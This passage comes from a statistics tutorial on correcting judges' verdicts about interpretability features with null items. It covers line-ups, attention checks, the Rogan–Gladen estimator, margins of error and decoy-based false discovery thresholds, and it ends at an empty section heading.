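Statisticians face a similar problem when they look for patterns in graphs, because a scatterplot of random numbers often seems to have a trend or a cluster. In 2009, Andreas Buja and colleagues proposed two procedures for dealing with this problem, and both also work for features.

In a line-up, the researcher places the real plot at a random position among null plots, made for example by shuffling the data, and asks someone who hasn't seen the data to pick the plot that stands out. With 19 null plots, a person who can't tell the real plot from the null plots has a 1 in 20 chance of picking it, so a correct pick is significant at the usual 5 percent level. If three people each see the real plot among different null plots, the chance that at least two of them pick it by luck is about 0.7 percent. The null plots should differ between people because a single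 null plot that happens to look striking could otherwise mislead all of them.

As in a two-choice task, being lenient doesn't help the judge, because he can choose only one of the 20 plots even though he may find a pattern in all of them. To test a feature this way, the researcher would hide its top-activating examples among sets from random directions.

With twenty sets of 20 excerpts, the judge has to go through 400 excerpts for a verdict on a single feature, which is feasible for images but hardly for text. With five sets, a judge who guesses will be right 20 percent of the time and has a 0.8 percent chance of getting three out of three right. A correct pick shows only that the real set differs from the null sets. The judge may have noticed its formatting, or picked it because it was the only set without a theme, so the line-up still needs sets with matching surface features and a question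 about the reason for the choice.

In the Rorschach procedure, named after the inkblot test, people see only null plots and say what they find in them. A researcher can run it before a study to learn what accidental patterns look like in her data. If judges keep reporting "legal language" for random directions, a real feature with that description needs extra evidence.

A Rorschach session also gives a false-alarm rate, but from people who saw no real items. This rate has the same weakness as one from a separate control group, so it should not replace the f from a mixed session.

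### Attention checks in published studies

Attention checks are more common than null items in studies with human participants. Borowski and colleagues used 18 per person in their first experiment and 32 per person in their second, and spread them randomly through the session. Participants missed 2 of 180 checks in the first experiment and 13 of 736 in the second. The researchers took this as a sign of high-quality data and excluded nobody.

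The miss rates of 1.1 and 1.8 percent suggest that people weren't paying attention in roughly 2 and 4 percent of trials, since an inattentive person still picks the right one of two images half the time. In the first experiment, the same people chose wrongly in 18 percent of trials with computer-generated reference images and in 8 percent with natural ones. Lapses in attention can account for only about one percentage point of either figure, so most of the errors must come from the difficulty of the task.

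Zimmermann and colleagues mixed 3 attention checks among 18 main trials, using units that two authors had picked by hand as very easy. Such a short test detects only people who are careless nearly all the time. Someone who guesses in a fifth of the trials and answers the other checks correctly has a 97 percent chance of getting at least two of the three right. The researchers therefore also excluded anyone who always chose the same side, read the instructions in under 20 seconds, or took less than 90 seconds or more than 15 minutes for the whole experiment. They set these rules before collecting data, with looser time limits for the group without references.

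Passing such checks doesn't reveal a judge's criterion. It also doesn't show whether people are doing the task as intended, which *Does Resistance to Style-Transfer Equal Global Shape Bias?* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested with a different catch trial. The study measured how well people and networks notice an object's overall shape. Participants saw three images for 0.8 seconds, an intact photograph and two scrambled versions with the same textures, and picked the odd one out. The intact photograph was always the right answer, so participants could have stopped comparing the images and just looked for it. After every ten standard trials, the researchers therefore showed two intact images, one a mirrored copy of the other, and a scrambled image, which was now the right answer.

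The idea is good, but people can easily anticipate a catch trial that comes at a fixed interval. The researchers also left these trials out of the final score of 85.5 percent, and you can't tell from that score alone which strategy people used. Judges of features may take shortcuts too, such as accepting any item where the highlighted word repeats. To test whether a feature responds to more than a single word, the session could include a few items that repeat one word in unrelated texts, which would expose this shortcut.

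### Deciding whom to exclude

Eye specialists have used rules for discarding unreliable answers for decades. In perimetry, a test that maps how well a person sees in different parts of the visual field, the patient presses a button whenever a point of light appears. In *False Positive Responses in Standard Automated Perimetry*, Heijl, Patella and colleagues (2021) describe how the accepted limits on false positives were set. They call the 1980s limit of 33 percent arbitrary. A later limit of 15 percent was based on the distribution of rates in a sample of tests, so it flagged uncommon rates, whether or not the tests were unreliable.

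Heijl and colleagues studied how much false positives matter in 125 patients with glaucoma or suspected glaucoma, who took three versions of the test on each of two visits. If a patient's false-positive rate was 10 percentage points higher on one visit, the measured overall sensitivity was only 0.3 to 0.6 decibels higher. Differences in the false-positive rate explained at most 11 percent of the variation between visits. One reason may be that the measured rates are noisy, which would weaken their correlation with sensitivity. One patient had a measured false-positive rate of zero even though the results showed all the typical signs of pressing the button too readily.

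The effect was larger in severe glaucoma, at 1.1 to 2.0 decibels. These patients can't see the light at many of the tested points, so they have more chances to press the button without seeing it. Similarly, false alarms distort a study of features most when few of the features carry a signal.

Perimetry tests check attention with bright lights that everyone should see, but these checks also turned out to be misleading. Missed lights depended more on eye damage than on the patient's alertness, and specialists no longer discard a test because of missed lights alone. A judge of features can likewise fail an "obvious" check while paying attention. Someone who has never programmed may miss a pattern in 20 code excerpts that any programmer would recognize at once. Attention checks should therefore use material that every judge knows.

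Excluding judges for accepting too many null items also biases the estimate of f downward if the same items are used for both. If every judge has a true f of 0.30 and sees 20 null items, and the researcher excludes anyone who accepts more than a third of them, about 39 percent of the judges will be excluded by chance. The remaining judges will have an average observed rate of 0.23, although their true rate is still 0.30. The researcher can avoid this bias by using one set of null items for exclusion and another for estimating f. Usually it is better to keep lenient judges and correct for their leniency, since a high f isn't a sign of carelessness.

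Some measures of carelessness need no extra trials. Newer perimetry programs estimate false positives from button presses made when the patient can't have seen a light, and Ungewiss and colleagues examined response times and their variability as signs of poor answers. For text features, researchers can easily record the time spent on each item. Twenty excerpts of 32 tokens contain roughly 480 words, which take about two minutes to read, so a judge who answers in ten seconds can't have read most of them. The researcher should use a pilot session to set the minimum time, because a practiced judge may need only a few excerpts to recognize a clear feature.

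| Study | Catch trials | Number | What the researchers did with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borowski and colleagues, first experiment | Copy of an image on the screen | 18 per person | Excluded nobody (2 of 180 missed) |
| Borowski and colleagues, second experiment | Copy of an image on the screen | 32 per person | Excluded nobody (13 of 736 missed) |
| Zimmermann and colleagues | Very easy units | 3 among 18 main trials | Required two of three correct |
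| Wen and colleagues | Usual right answer reversed | 1 after every 10 trials | Left them out of the score |
| Ungewiss and colleagues | False-positive and false-negative trials | 25 percent each | Monitored response quality |

### How many null items

A judge with no false alarms on a few null items may still have a substantial false-alarm rate. If the true rate is f, the chance of no false alarms in n independent null items is (1 − f)ⁿ. For 30 items, this chance stays above 5 percent until f reaches 9.5 percent, which is the one-sided upper limit on f. Dividing 3 by the number of items approximates this limit. The stricter two-sided interval, which gave an upper limit of 3.6 percent for Lindsey's 100 trials, would give 11.6 percent here.

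When there are false alarms, the number of null items needed for a 95 percent margin of error m is approximately

n = 1.96² × f(1 − f) / m²

When f is near 0.20, a margin of 10 percentage points requires about 61 items and a margin of 5 points requires 246. Halving the margin always requires four times as many items.

| Null items | Highest plausible f after no false alarms | Margin if f is near 20% |
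|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | ±25 points |
| 20 | 14% | ±18 points |
| 30 | 9.5% | ±14 points |
| 61 | 4.8% | ±10 points |
| 100 | 3.0% | ±8 points |
| 246 | 1.2% | ±5 points |

The margins for the smallest numbers are rough, because the formula assumes a symmetrical interval and f can't fall below zero.

Many eye tests are at the top of this table. The test in *An Open-source Static Threshold Perimetry Test Using Remote Eye-tracking (Eyecatcher)* includes about 21 catch trials on average. Half of these are blank and half use the brightest possible light, which leaves only about ten null items per test. A patient who never presses the button on a blank trial could still have a true false-alarm rate of 26 percent. *Fundus-controlled perimetry (microperimetry)* makes the same point about a related test, which shows a light to the eye's blind spot only about once a minute, so the measured rate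 is likely to differ from the patient's true rate.

These calculations assume independent verdicts. If five judges all see the same 20 null items, they give 100 verdicts, but an item that fools one judge will often fool the others. With a correlation of 0.5 between two judges' verdicts on the same item, the 100 verdicts are equivalent to only 100 / (1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 33, independent ones. If each judge sees a different set of 20 null items, the equivalent number is close to the full 100, as long as the researcher only wants the average f of those five people. Each type of null item also needs enough items of its own. With 60 random directions and ten random input sets, the estimate is good for the directions but very rough for the input sets.

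Suppose the researcher has 180 features, 60 random directions and four judges. She splits the items evenly without overlap, so each judge gets 45 features and 15 random directions. At two minutes per item, each session takes two hours. Together, the judges' verdicts give an estimate of f, averaged across the judges, to within about 10 points. This average applies to their combined verdicts because each judge saw the same proportion of real and null items.

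She would learn little about any single judge, since someone with no false alarms on 15 null items could still have an f of 18 percent. To estimate f for each judge to within 10 points, she would have to show all 60 random directions to everyone. Adding them to the 45 features would make more than half of each session null and push the judges toward stricter verdicts. If she kept the null share at a quarter, each judge would have to rate all 180 features as well, which would take eight hours per person.

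## Correcting the share of positive findings

Once a researcher knows how often her judge accepts null items, she can estimate how many of the real items carry a signal. The positive rate p is an average of the hit rate h and the false-alarm rate f, weighted by the true share θ:

p = hθ + f(1 − θ)

Subtracting f from both sides gives p − f = (h − f)θ, and therefore

θ = (p − f) / (h − f)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test, and it is now called the Rogan–Gladen estimator. In the example of 100 features, p is 0.54, f is 0.30 and h is 0.90, so the formula gives 0.24 / 0.60 = 0.40, the true share.

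*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies the formula to language models that grade other models' answers. One of its examples is a judge with the same h and f as the one here. This judge's positive rate is too high if fewer than 75 percent of the items carry a signal, and too low if more do. At exactly 75 percent, the judge produces as many false positives as misses, so the errors cancel. A raw positive rate can therefore also understate how good a method is, but only if most of the method's features are meaningful.

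### When the hit rate is unknown

Null items provide f but not h. To measure h, the researcher needs items that she knows carry a signal, and these are harder to make. She could assemble 20 excerpts that all mention court cases, with the relevant words highlighted. She could also use features that have passed a strict test, like the "board" feature that Kissane and colleagues checked against a written rule. In a steering study, she could tell the unsteered model to write about the sea to get text with a known theme.

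Without such items, she can set h to 1. Lowering h makes the denominator smaller and the estimate larger, so as long as p is above f, h = 1 gives the lowest possible θ:

θ ≥ (p − f) / (1 − f)

In the example this is 0.24 / 0.70, or 0.34. Ignoring sampling error, the researcher can conclude that at least 34 of the 100 features carry a signal without knowing how often the judge misses one. The verdicts alone give no useful upper bound, because h could be as low as 0.54, in which case every feature would carry a signal. If she is confident that h is at least 0.80, she can put the true share between 0.34 and 0.48.

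Known items that are too easy make the estimate too low. If the judge accepts 98 percent of the made-up court-case sets but only 90 percent of real features with a signal, using 0.98 for h gives a share of 0.35, close to the lower bound, instead of 0.40. Known items that are too hard are more dangerous because they inflate the estimate. If the judge accepts only 75 percent of them, the estimate rises to 0.53. Easy items are therefore the safer choice for a researcher who can't match the difficulty of real features.

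### Skill and criterion

Judges can be equally skilled and still have very different positive rates. Signal detection theory measures skill with d′ and uses c for the criterion, which is how much evidence a judge requires before giving a positive answer. The table compares the judge from the example with a stricter judge who sees the same features.

| | Lenient judge | Strict judge |
|---|---|---|
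| h | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| f | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| d′ | 1.81 | 1.81 |
| c | −0.38 | +0.38 |
| Positive rate p | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Corrected share | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Lower bound with h = 1 | 0.34 | 0.27 |

The judges' positive rates differ by 20 points, but the corrected shares are the same. The lower bounds differ because the strict judge misses more signals, and setting h to 1 ignores those misses. Lower bounds from different judges are therefore a poor basis for comparing two methods.

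The correction works best for judges who are neither very lenient nor very strict, because its precision depends on the gap h − f rather than on d′. Both judges in the table have a gap of 0.60. An equally skilled but much more lenient judge, with the same d′, might accept 99 percent of the items with a signal and 70 percent of those without one. The gap would then be only 0.29, making the corrected share far less certain.

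A judge who always says no is the opposite extreme. This judge has a false-alarm rate of zero, but h is also zero, so the formula becomes 0 / 0. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a similar problem with a language model that checked the work of AI agents handling transactions. The model flagged nothing in one batch, and the paper concludes that such a result can't bound the true rate without independent human data. If h could be zero, the true share could be anything, but an estimate of h would limit it. For example, if a judge is known to catch one signal in five and accepts none of 100 items, at most about 15 percent of the items are likely to carry a signal.

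### The margin of error

The corrected share is less certain than the raw positive rate, because p, f and h are all estimates. If they come from separate items, the variance of the corrected share is approximately

[var p + (1 − θ)² var f + θ² var h] / (h − f)²

The variance of each rate is the rate times one minus the rate, divided by the number of items used to estimate it. The variances of f and h are weighted differently because errors in f affect only the items without a signal, and errors in h affect only the items with one. Dividing by (h − f)² enlarges all three variance terms.

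Suppose the judge sees the 100 features along with 30 null items and 30 items with a known signal. The terms in the brackets are then 0.0025 for p, 0.0025 for f and 0.0005 for h, and the estimate is 0.40 ± 0.24. An ordinary 95 percent interval around the positive rate would be much narrower, from 0.44 to 0.64, but would not contain the true share of 0.40.

| Features | Null items | Known items | 95 percent margin |
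|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | 30 | ±0.24 |
| 100 | 30 | 120 | ±0.23 |
| 100 | 120 | 30 | ±0.20 |
| 400 | 30 | 30 | ±0.20 |
| 400 | 120 | 120 | ±0.12 |

Adding 90 null items helps as much as adding 300 features. Adding 90 known items hardly helps, because the judge's hit rate is already fairly certain and fewer than half of the features carry a signal. But with 90 more null items, the session would then have 120, almost half of its total, and the judge might become stricter. Including known items partly offsets this effect by making signals more common.

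#### Better intervals for small samples

The simple margin is unreliable when there are few items or when a rate is close to 0 or 1. If the judge accepts none of the 30 null items, for example, the formula treats f as known to be exactly zero. Lee and colleagues use an interval that Zsolt Lang and Jenő Reiczigel published in 2014. Their method adds one acceptance and one rejection to the counts for f and for h, adds about two of each to the count for p, and then shifts the center of the interval slightly. For the example with 30 null and 30 known items, this interval runs from 0.13 to 0.64, compared with 0.16 to 0.64 for the simple version.

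They tested this interval in 10,000 simulated studies for each of 21 true shares, with 1,000 judged items and 200 items with known answers. It contained the true share about 95 percent of the time. The ordinary interval around the raw rate almost never contained it, except at a few values of the true share where the judge's errors canceled out.

Neither formula works when verdicts depend on each other, for instance because five judges rated the same features. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had this problem when it used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of review comments were similar, since many pairs came from the same paper. The researchers used a bootstrap, which repeats the calculation many times on randomly redrawn data. In each of 10,000 rounds, they drew 82 papers with replacement, kept all the pairs from each, drew new values of h and f based on the 164 pairs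 with known answers, and applied the formula. The middle 95 percent of the results formed the interval. In a feature study, the researcher would redraw whole features and whole null items, each with all its verdicts.

#### How to divide the calibration items

Calibration items are the items with known answers, both null items and items with a signal. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, derive the best way to divide a fixed number of them:

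null items : known items = (1 − θ)√(f(1 − f)) : θ√(h(1 − h))

In the example, the best ratio of null to known items is about 2.3 to 1, so 60 calibration items would be split into 42 null items and 18 known ones. Lee and colleagues have a simpler rule that uses only p, f and h, but it assumes a judge who is nearly always right. For the judge in the example, it gives a ratio of about 1.5 to 1. They suggest starting with around ten items of each kind to get rough values of f and h, then using those values to decide how to split the rest.

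Here the 42/18 split reduces the margin only from 0.24 to 0.23. Using the best ratio helps more when signals are rare, because almost all the calibration items should then be null.

### When correction does more harm than good

A judge with h = 0.60 and f = 0.40 does better than chance. But with 100 features, 30 null items and 30 known items, the corrected share would be 0.40 ± 0.80, an interval that includes every possible share from 0 to 1. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends reporting the gap h − f and its confidence interval before relying on any corrected figure, and making weaker claims if the gap is small.

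Even with a good judge, the raw rate can be closer to the truth than the corrected one, as Matthias Greiner showed for disease surveys in 2003. If 70 of the 100 features carried a signal, the judge from the example would accept about 72 of the 100, because the errors nearly cancel. The raw rate would typically be off by about 5 points, and the corrected share by about 11. But the researcher can't know that the errors cancel without knowing the true share, so it is best to report the raw rate alongside the corrected one.

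#### Rare signals

Correction is also unreliable when very few items carry a signal. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) uses a language model to find cases of harm to pregnant women and fetuses in police crash reports. It warns that when about one report in a thousand describes a case, false positives will outnumber true cases unless the model is almost perfect. Most of the uncertainty in the corrected share then comes from the false-alarm rate.

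The same could happen to a researcher looking for features related to deception. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 features are related to it, and the judge has an h of 0.90 and an f of 0.05. The judge accepts about 67 features, 49 of them wrongly. With 100 null items and a precisely known h, the corrected share is 2 percent, plus or minus 5 percentage points, so she can't conclude that any such features exist.

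*Counting the Uncounted* avoids the problem by screening the reports first and applying the correction only to those that passed, 78 percent of which described a real case. The researchers separately estimated how many cases the screen had missed and added them. A researcher could screen features similarly, for example with a keyword search of their top-activating examples. She would then need to put her null items through the same search, because a random direction whose examples contain the word "lie" is more likely to fool the judge than one whose examples don't.

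#### Estimates below zero

When few or no features carry a signal, p can fall below f by chance, and the formula gives a negative share. Researchers usually report this as zero, which is reasonable for a single result but distorts averages. Suppose a researcher uses the judge from the example to study many SAEs in which no feature carries a signal, with 100 features and 30 null items per SAE. About half the estimates will be negative. If she replaces these with zero before averaging, her average will be about 6 percent, although the true share is zero. She should average the original estimates, including the negative ones, and replace a negative result with zero only at the end.

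### Testing a claim about the share

Often the researcher only needs to know whether the share exceeds some level. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents such a test, for certifying that a model's failure rate is below a limit. The test converts the limit for the true rate into a limit for the judge's positive rate, then adjusts the converted limit for the uncertainty in h, f and p.

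The method also works in the other direction. Suppose the researcher wants to claim that more than a quarter of her features carry a signal. If exactly a quarter did, the judge would accept 0.30 + 0.60 × 0.25, or 45 percent, of them. With 100 features, 30 null items and 30 known items, the allowance for chance at the 5 percent level adds another 13 points, so the judge would have to accept at least 59 features to support the claim. The judge accepted 54, which isn't enough for that claim but is enough to claim that more than 15 percent of the features carry a signal.

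### Comparing two methods

One set of null items seems to be enough for comparing two types of SAE. If f and h are the same for both, the difference between the corrected shares equals the difference between the positive rates, divided by h − f. With h − f = 0.6, the 12-point gap between 54 and 66 accepted features becomes the true gap of 20 points.

However, the judge may find the meaningless features of one type more convincing, perhaps because they respond to more common words. Suppose that 40 percent of the features of each type carry a signal, but f is 0.30 for the first type and 0.40 for the second. The judge accepts 54 percent of the first and 60 percent of the second. If the researcher uses f = 0.30 for both, the corrected share is 10 points higher for the second type. If the judge's gap were only 0.20, the same difference in f would make the second type's corrected share 30 points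 higher.

Fiedler found errors of this kind in real data when he used Mistral Large to judge how well two other language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions. Gemma's accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen's, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points lower. Correcting the verdicts with shared values of h and f put it 33 points lower, with a 95 percent interval from 19 to 49 points lower. The judge's gap was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. With separate values for each model, the interval ran from 64 points lower to 53 points higher, too wide to show which model was more accurate.

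On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate, and the difference between the judge's gaps was small enough to be chance. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points lower, with an interval that excluded zero. A researcher comparing two SAE types should therefore not rely on checking whether the gaps differ, but should make null items that match the features of each type and estimate f separately for each.

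### Corrections that use true labels

Other methods give narrower intervals, but they require the true answer for a random sample of the real items. In prediction-powered inference, the researcher measures how far the judge's positive rate is from the true rate in that sample and subtracts the difference from the judge's overall rate. Suppose she tests 20 of the 100 features thoroughly and finds that 9 carry a signal, while the judge accepted 12 of the 20. The judge's rate was 15 points too high in this sample, so the corrected share for all the features is 0.54 − 0.15 = 0.39.

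Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compared such methods with the Rogan–Gladen estimator. They used people's choices between two AI models' answers, and treated about 40 to 50 choices per comparison as known. The gap h − f for their language-model judges was between 0.14 and 0.46. The Rogan–Gladen estimator's 90 percent intervals were 0.76 to 0.96 wide, so they covered nearly every possible value. The best alternatives, including a refined version of prediction-powered inference, had intervals 0.27 to 0.30 wide. The refined version adjusts the judge's weight, and relies mainly on the true labels if the judge is poor.

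Null items can't replace the random sample in these methods. They are made to lack a signal, so they show how the judge treats meaningless items but not how many real items are meaningless. The Rogan–Gladen estimator doesn't need that information, so it suits interpretability research, where true labels for real features are rare. Lee and colleagues found that it also remained unbiased when the share of items with a signal differed between the calibration set and the judged set, while the alternatives they tested became biased.

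If the researcher can test each feature thoroughly, they may not need the judge. Choi and colleagues derived a formula for how many true labels a calibrated judge saves. For the judge in the example, the formula shows that 60 calibration items and unlimited verdicts are only about as informative as thorough tests of 33 randomly chosen features. The judge is still worth using if a script can produce null items in seconds and a thorough test takes a day.

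In the paper's experiments, eight AI models judged each other's answers to the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro. Even under ideal conditions, using a judge required fewer human labels than checking a random sample of answers in only 6 of the 56 combinations of model and judge. High accuracy did not guarantee a useful judge. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84 percent of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but calibrating it would have taken four times as many labels as direct checking. GPT-5.5 answered about 81 percent of the questions correctly, so a judge that accepted every answer would have been almost as accurate.

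Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, propose a method for small samples that estimates θ, h and f together but keeps h and f within ranges that the labeled items make plausible. This adds a little bias but reduces random error. The typical squared error fell by up to about 9 percent compared with other methods, and by up to about 30 percent when they also grouped the items by the judge's confidence and estimated the rates for each group. These gains are useful, but they don't make up for a poor judge.

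### Corrected results for the BERT study

Bolukbasi and colleagues had no items with a known signal, so only the lower bound is available for their annotators. The following figures are calculated from their published counts. Both annotators found a pattern in 80 percent of the neurons and 14 percent of the random sentence sets. The lower bound is therefore

(0.80 − 0.14) / (1 − 0.14) = 0.77

For at least 77 percent of the neurons, with a margin of about 19 points, the top-activating sentences had more in common than random sentences do. Single annotators' verdicts, with rates of 84 and 33 percent, give almost the same bound of 76 percent. This agreement is reassuring because the true share shouldn't depend on whether the researcher counts one verdict or requires two.

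With random directions as the null items, f is 82 percent, which is higher than the positive rate for neurons, so the lower bound is zero. Because the annotators accepted so many random directions, the correction divides by at most 0.18, and the interval covers every share from 0 to 100 percent. The lower bound of zero therefore doesn't show that none of the neurons stand for anything special.

Both corrected figures come from the same 25 neurons, so a report of either should name the null items.

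### Corrected results for the vision study

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* corrects the two networks' earlier scores by subtracting the baseline that people reached without informative examples. ResNet-50 scored 83 percent against a baseline of 60.0 percent, a difference of 23.0 points. ViT-B/32 scored 80 percent against 53.6 percent, a difference of 26.4 points (the paper gives 27). The correction therefore ranks ViT-B/32 above ResNet-50, reversing their original order.

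Another common correction divides the difference by the room left above the baseline. This is the same formula as the lower bound with h = 1:

ResNet-50: (83 − 60.0) / (100 − 60.0) = 57.5 percent

ViT-B/32: (80 − 53.6) / (100 − 53.6) = 56.9 percent

After this second correction, the networks are almost tied, with ResNet-50 slightly ahead. The correction is calculated from the published figures and is not a result from the paper.

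The corrections disagree because they make different assumptions about how elimination and understanding overlap. If people either know the answer or guess, as in the simple model used earlier, they knew it through elimination or understanding in 66 percent of the ResNet-50 trials and 60 percent of the ViT-B/32 trials. Elimination provided the answer in 20 percent of the baseline trials for ResNet-50 and 7 percent for ViT-B/32. The share of trials in which people understood the unit depends on how often they could have found the answer both ways.

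| Assumption | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| People never understand a unit when they can eliminate an image | 46% | 53% |
| The two are independent | 57.5% | 56.9% |
| People always understand a unit when they can eliminate an image | 66% | 60% |

The first row matches subtraction, with the differences doubled because a guess is right half the time. The second matches division, and the third matches the uncorrected ranking. The second row seems a more natural starting point than the first, since there is no obvious reason why people would fail to understand exactly the units for which elimination works. The truth may well lie between the second and third rows, because clear units are probably easier both to understand and to answer by elimination.

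Subtracting the baselines produces a 3.4-point lead, but sampling error in the two baselines alone puts a margin of about 3 points on it, and sampling error in the raw scores adds more. The researchers are right that raw scores aren't comparable across networks, but the data don't show which of the two networks is more interpretable.

### Are null items like meaningless features?

All these corrections assume that judges accept null items as often as they accept real items that contain no signal. The researcher can't test this directly, because she doesn't know which real items lack a signal. The table shows how much the corrected share in the example depends on f, with p fixed at 0.54.

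| f | Corrected share with h = 0.90 | Lower bound with h = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.43 |
| 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

If the null items are too easy to recognize, the measured f is too low and the corrected share is too high. Suppose judges would accept 30 percent of meaningless features but accept only 10 percent of the null items, because the highlighted words look odd. The researcher would then report a share of 0.55 instead of 0.40. The lower bound would also be too high, so it is a safe minimum only if f is right.

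A random direction used as a null item can also have a real pattern. If the claim is only that features have a clear meaning, counting a judge's acceptance of that direction as a false alarm makes the corrected share of positive findings too low.

Meaningless features may also differ from null items in unplanned ways. For example, judges may accept features with several unrelated meanings more readily than they accept random directions. Adding more null items won't solve this problem, because it only narrows the interval around the wrong value.

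The error can arise even if each null item is realistic, because the mix of items may be wrong. Suppose a judge accepts 10 percent of meaningless features that fire rarely and 50 percent of those that fire often. If the null items are split evenly between the two kinds, f appears to be 0.30. But if 50 of the 60 meaningless features fire often, the judge will accept 26 of them instead of 18. The positive rate then rises to 0.62, and the corrected share is 0.53 instead of 0.40.

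The researcher can avoid this by dividing the features into groups by firing rate, estimating f and the corrected share within each group, and averaging the shares, weighted by group size. She needs enough null items in every group, and grouping only helps with differences she has thought of. A simpler check is to use two or three kinds of plausible null items and calculate the corrected share with each. If f is 0.20 for one kind and 0.40 for another, the share is between 0.28 and 0.49 before accounting for sampling error, and that range belongs in the result.

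## Deciding which individual findings to keep

A researcher who knows that about 40 of her 100 features carry a signal still doesn't know which 40. The correction applies to the whole group and leaves the 36 hits mixed with the 18 false alarms. To decide how far to trust an accepted feature, she needs the chance that a positive verdict is right:

chance right = hθ / p

The numerator is the share of all features that the judge accepts correctly, and the denominator is the share it accepts, correctly or not. In the example, the ratio is 0.90 × 0.40 / 0.54, or two thirds. The false discovery rate is the expected share of accepted items that are wrong, which here is the remaining third.

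The same judge is much less trustworthy when real signals are rare. The table compares the lenient and strict judges from the previous section, who are equally skilled.

| Features with a signal | Chance right, lenient judge (h = 0.90, f = 0.30) | Chance right, strict judge (h = 0.70, f = 0.10) |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 88% | 94% |
| 40% | 67% | 82% |
| 20% | 43% | 64% |
| 10% | 25% | 44% |
| 2% | 6% | 13% |

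Both judges give the same corrected share, but the strict judge is better at picking features. When 40 of 100 features are signals, the strict judge accepts 28 features correctly and 6 wrongly. The lenient judge correctly accepts 8 more but also wrongly accepts 12 more.

A researcher who has only null items, and so doesn't know h, can still put an upper limit on the share of accepted features that are wrong. The lower bound on the share of features with a signal was 34 percent, so at most 66 features lack one. The judge would accept about 30 percent of those, so at most about 20 of the 54 accepted features are wrong, which is close to the actual 18.

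### Setting a threshold on a rating scale

The two-thirds figure is an average over all 54 accepted features, some of which may have been far more convincing than others. Ratings preserve those differences, which yes-or-no verdicts lose, and researchers can then use the null items' ratings to choose a cutoff.

Suppose judges rate 200 features and 100 null items from 1 to 5, without knowing which are which, and ten null items get a 4 or 5. If none of the features carried a signal, about 20 of them would also get a 4 or 5. Some features probably do carry a signal, so fewer than 200 can cause false alarms, and the expected number of false alarms is at most about 20.

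| Features kept | Real items | Null items | False findings expected, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated 4 or 5 | 80 | 10 | 20 of 80 (25%) |
| Rated 5 | 40 | 2 | 4 of 40 (10%) |
| Rated exactly 4 | 40 | 8 | 16 of 40 (40%) |

The last row matters if she wants to show a single feature in a paper. A feature rated 4 belongs to a group in which up to 25 percent of the findings are false. Most of those false findings are rated 4, so she shouldn't describe any one of the 4s as 75 percent certain.

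The lower bound on the true share also tightens these limits. With 40 percent of the features and 10 percent of the null items rated 4 or higher, at least a third of the features carry a signal. At most 133 features can then cause false alarms, so the limit on expected false alarms falls to 13 of the 80 features rated 4 or 5, and to about 3 of the 40 rated 5.

Sampling error is a bigger problem for the strict threshold, because only two null items got a 5. The 95 percent interval for 2 in 100 reaches 7 percent, which would mean 14 false findings among the 40 features. Even if no null item had got a 5, the true rate could be 3 percent, or 6 false findings. Strict thresholds therefore need more null items than lenient ones.

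Trying several thresholds and keeping the one with the best results makes the error rate look lower than it is. The researcher can avoid this by using half of the null items to choose the threshold and the other half to count false alarms. The right threshold depends on how the findings will be used. A list in which a quarter of the findings are false may be fine for choosing features to test further, but not if other people will use it without checking.

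### Decoys in protein identification

Biochemists have long set thresholds this way. To identify proteins, they break them into short pieces called peptides and use a mass spectrometer to record each peptide's spectrum, the pattern of its fragment masses. A program then searches a database for the peptide that best fits each spectrum. Most such programs return a match even when there is no correct one, much as some judges name a pattern in any set of sentences.

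The remedy is to search a second database of decoys, which are reversed or shuffled protein sequences. A match to a decoy is almost certainly wrong. *Current challenges in software solutions for mass spectrometry-based quantitative proteomics* credits Moore and colleagues with proposing the method in 2002. The primary paper on it, Elias and Gygi's *Target-decoy search strategy for increased confidence in large-scale protein identifications* (2007), examines its assumptions and the error of its estimates.

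Käll, Storey and colleagues (2008), in *Assigning Significance to Peptides Identified by Tandem Mass Spectrometry Using Decoy Databases*, work through an example with 34,499 yeast spectra. At a score of 3.0 or higher, 3,849 spectra matched a real sequence and 219 matched a decoy. The two searches were nearly the same size, so about 219 of the 3,849 matches, or 5.7 percent, should be wrong.

They then tighten this figure by estimating what share of all the real matches is wrong. Nearly all low-scoring matches are wrong, so comparing the numbers of real and decoy matches at low scores shows roughly what that share is. The lower bound on the true share uses the same reasoning. Their estimate is 86 percent, which lowers the error rate from 5.7 to 4.9 percent. When they allowed 1 percent of errors, the refinement raised the number of accepted matches from 2,123 to 2,320.

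A stricter threshold doesn't always give a lower estimated error rate. In the yeast data, four decoys passed at thresholds of both 4.14 and 3.98, but 1,294 real matches passed at 3.98 and only 919 at 4.14, so the estimated error rate was lower at 3.98. Käll and colleagues therefore give each match a q-value, the lowest estimated error rate at which that match would still be accepted. *Non-parametric estimation of posterior error probabilities associated with peptides* (2008), by three of the same researchers, estimates the chance that a particular match is wrong, which corresponds to the row for features rated exactly 4.

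#### Letting real items and decoys compete

Elias and Gygi prefer to search real sequences and decoys together, so that the two compete for each spectrum. Judges could similarly compare a feature with a matched null item and choose the one with the clearer pattern. As in a line-up, a lenient judge gains no advantage, because they must still choose one. If the feature has no signal, each should win about half the time. If features win 75 of 100 pairs, their 25 losses suggest that about 25 of their wins were also luck.

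#### Checking the decoys

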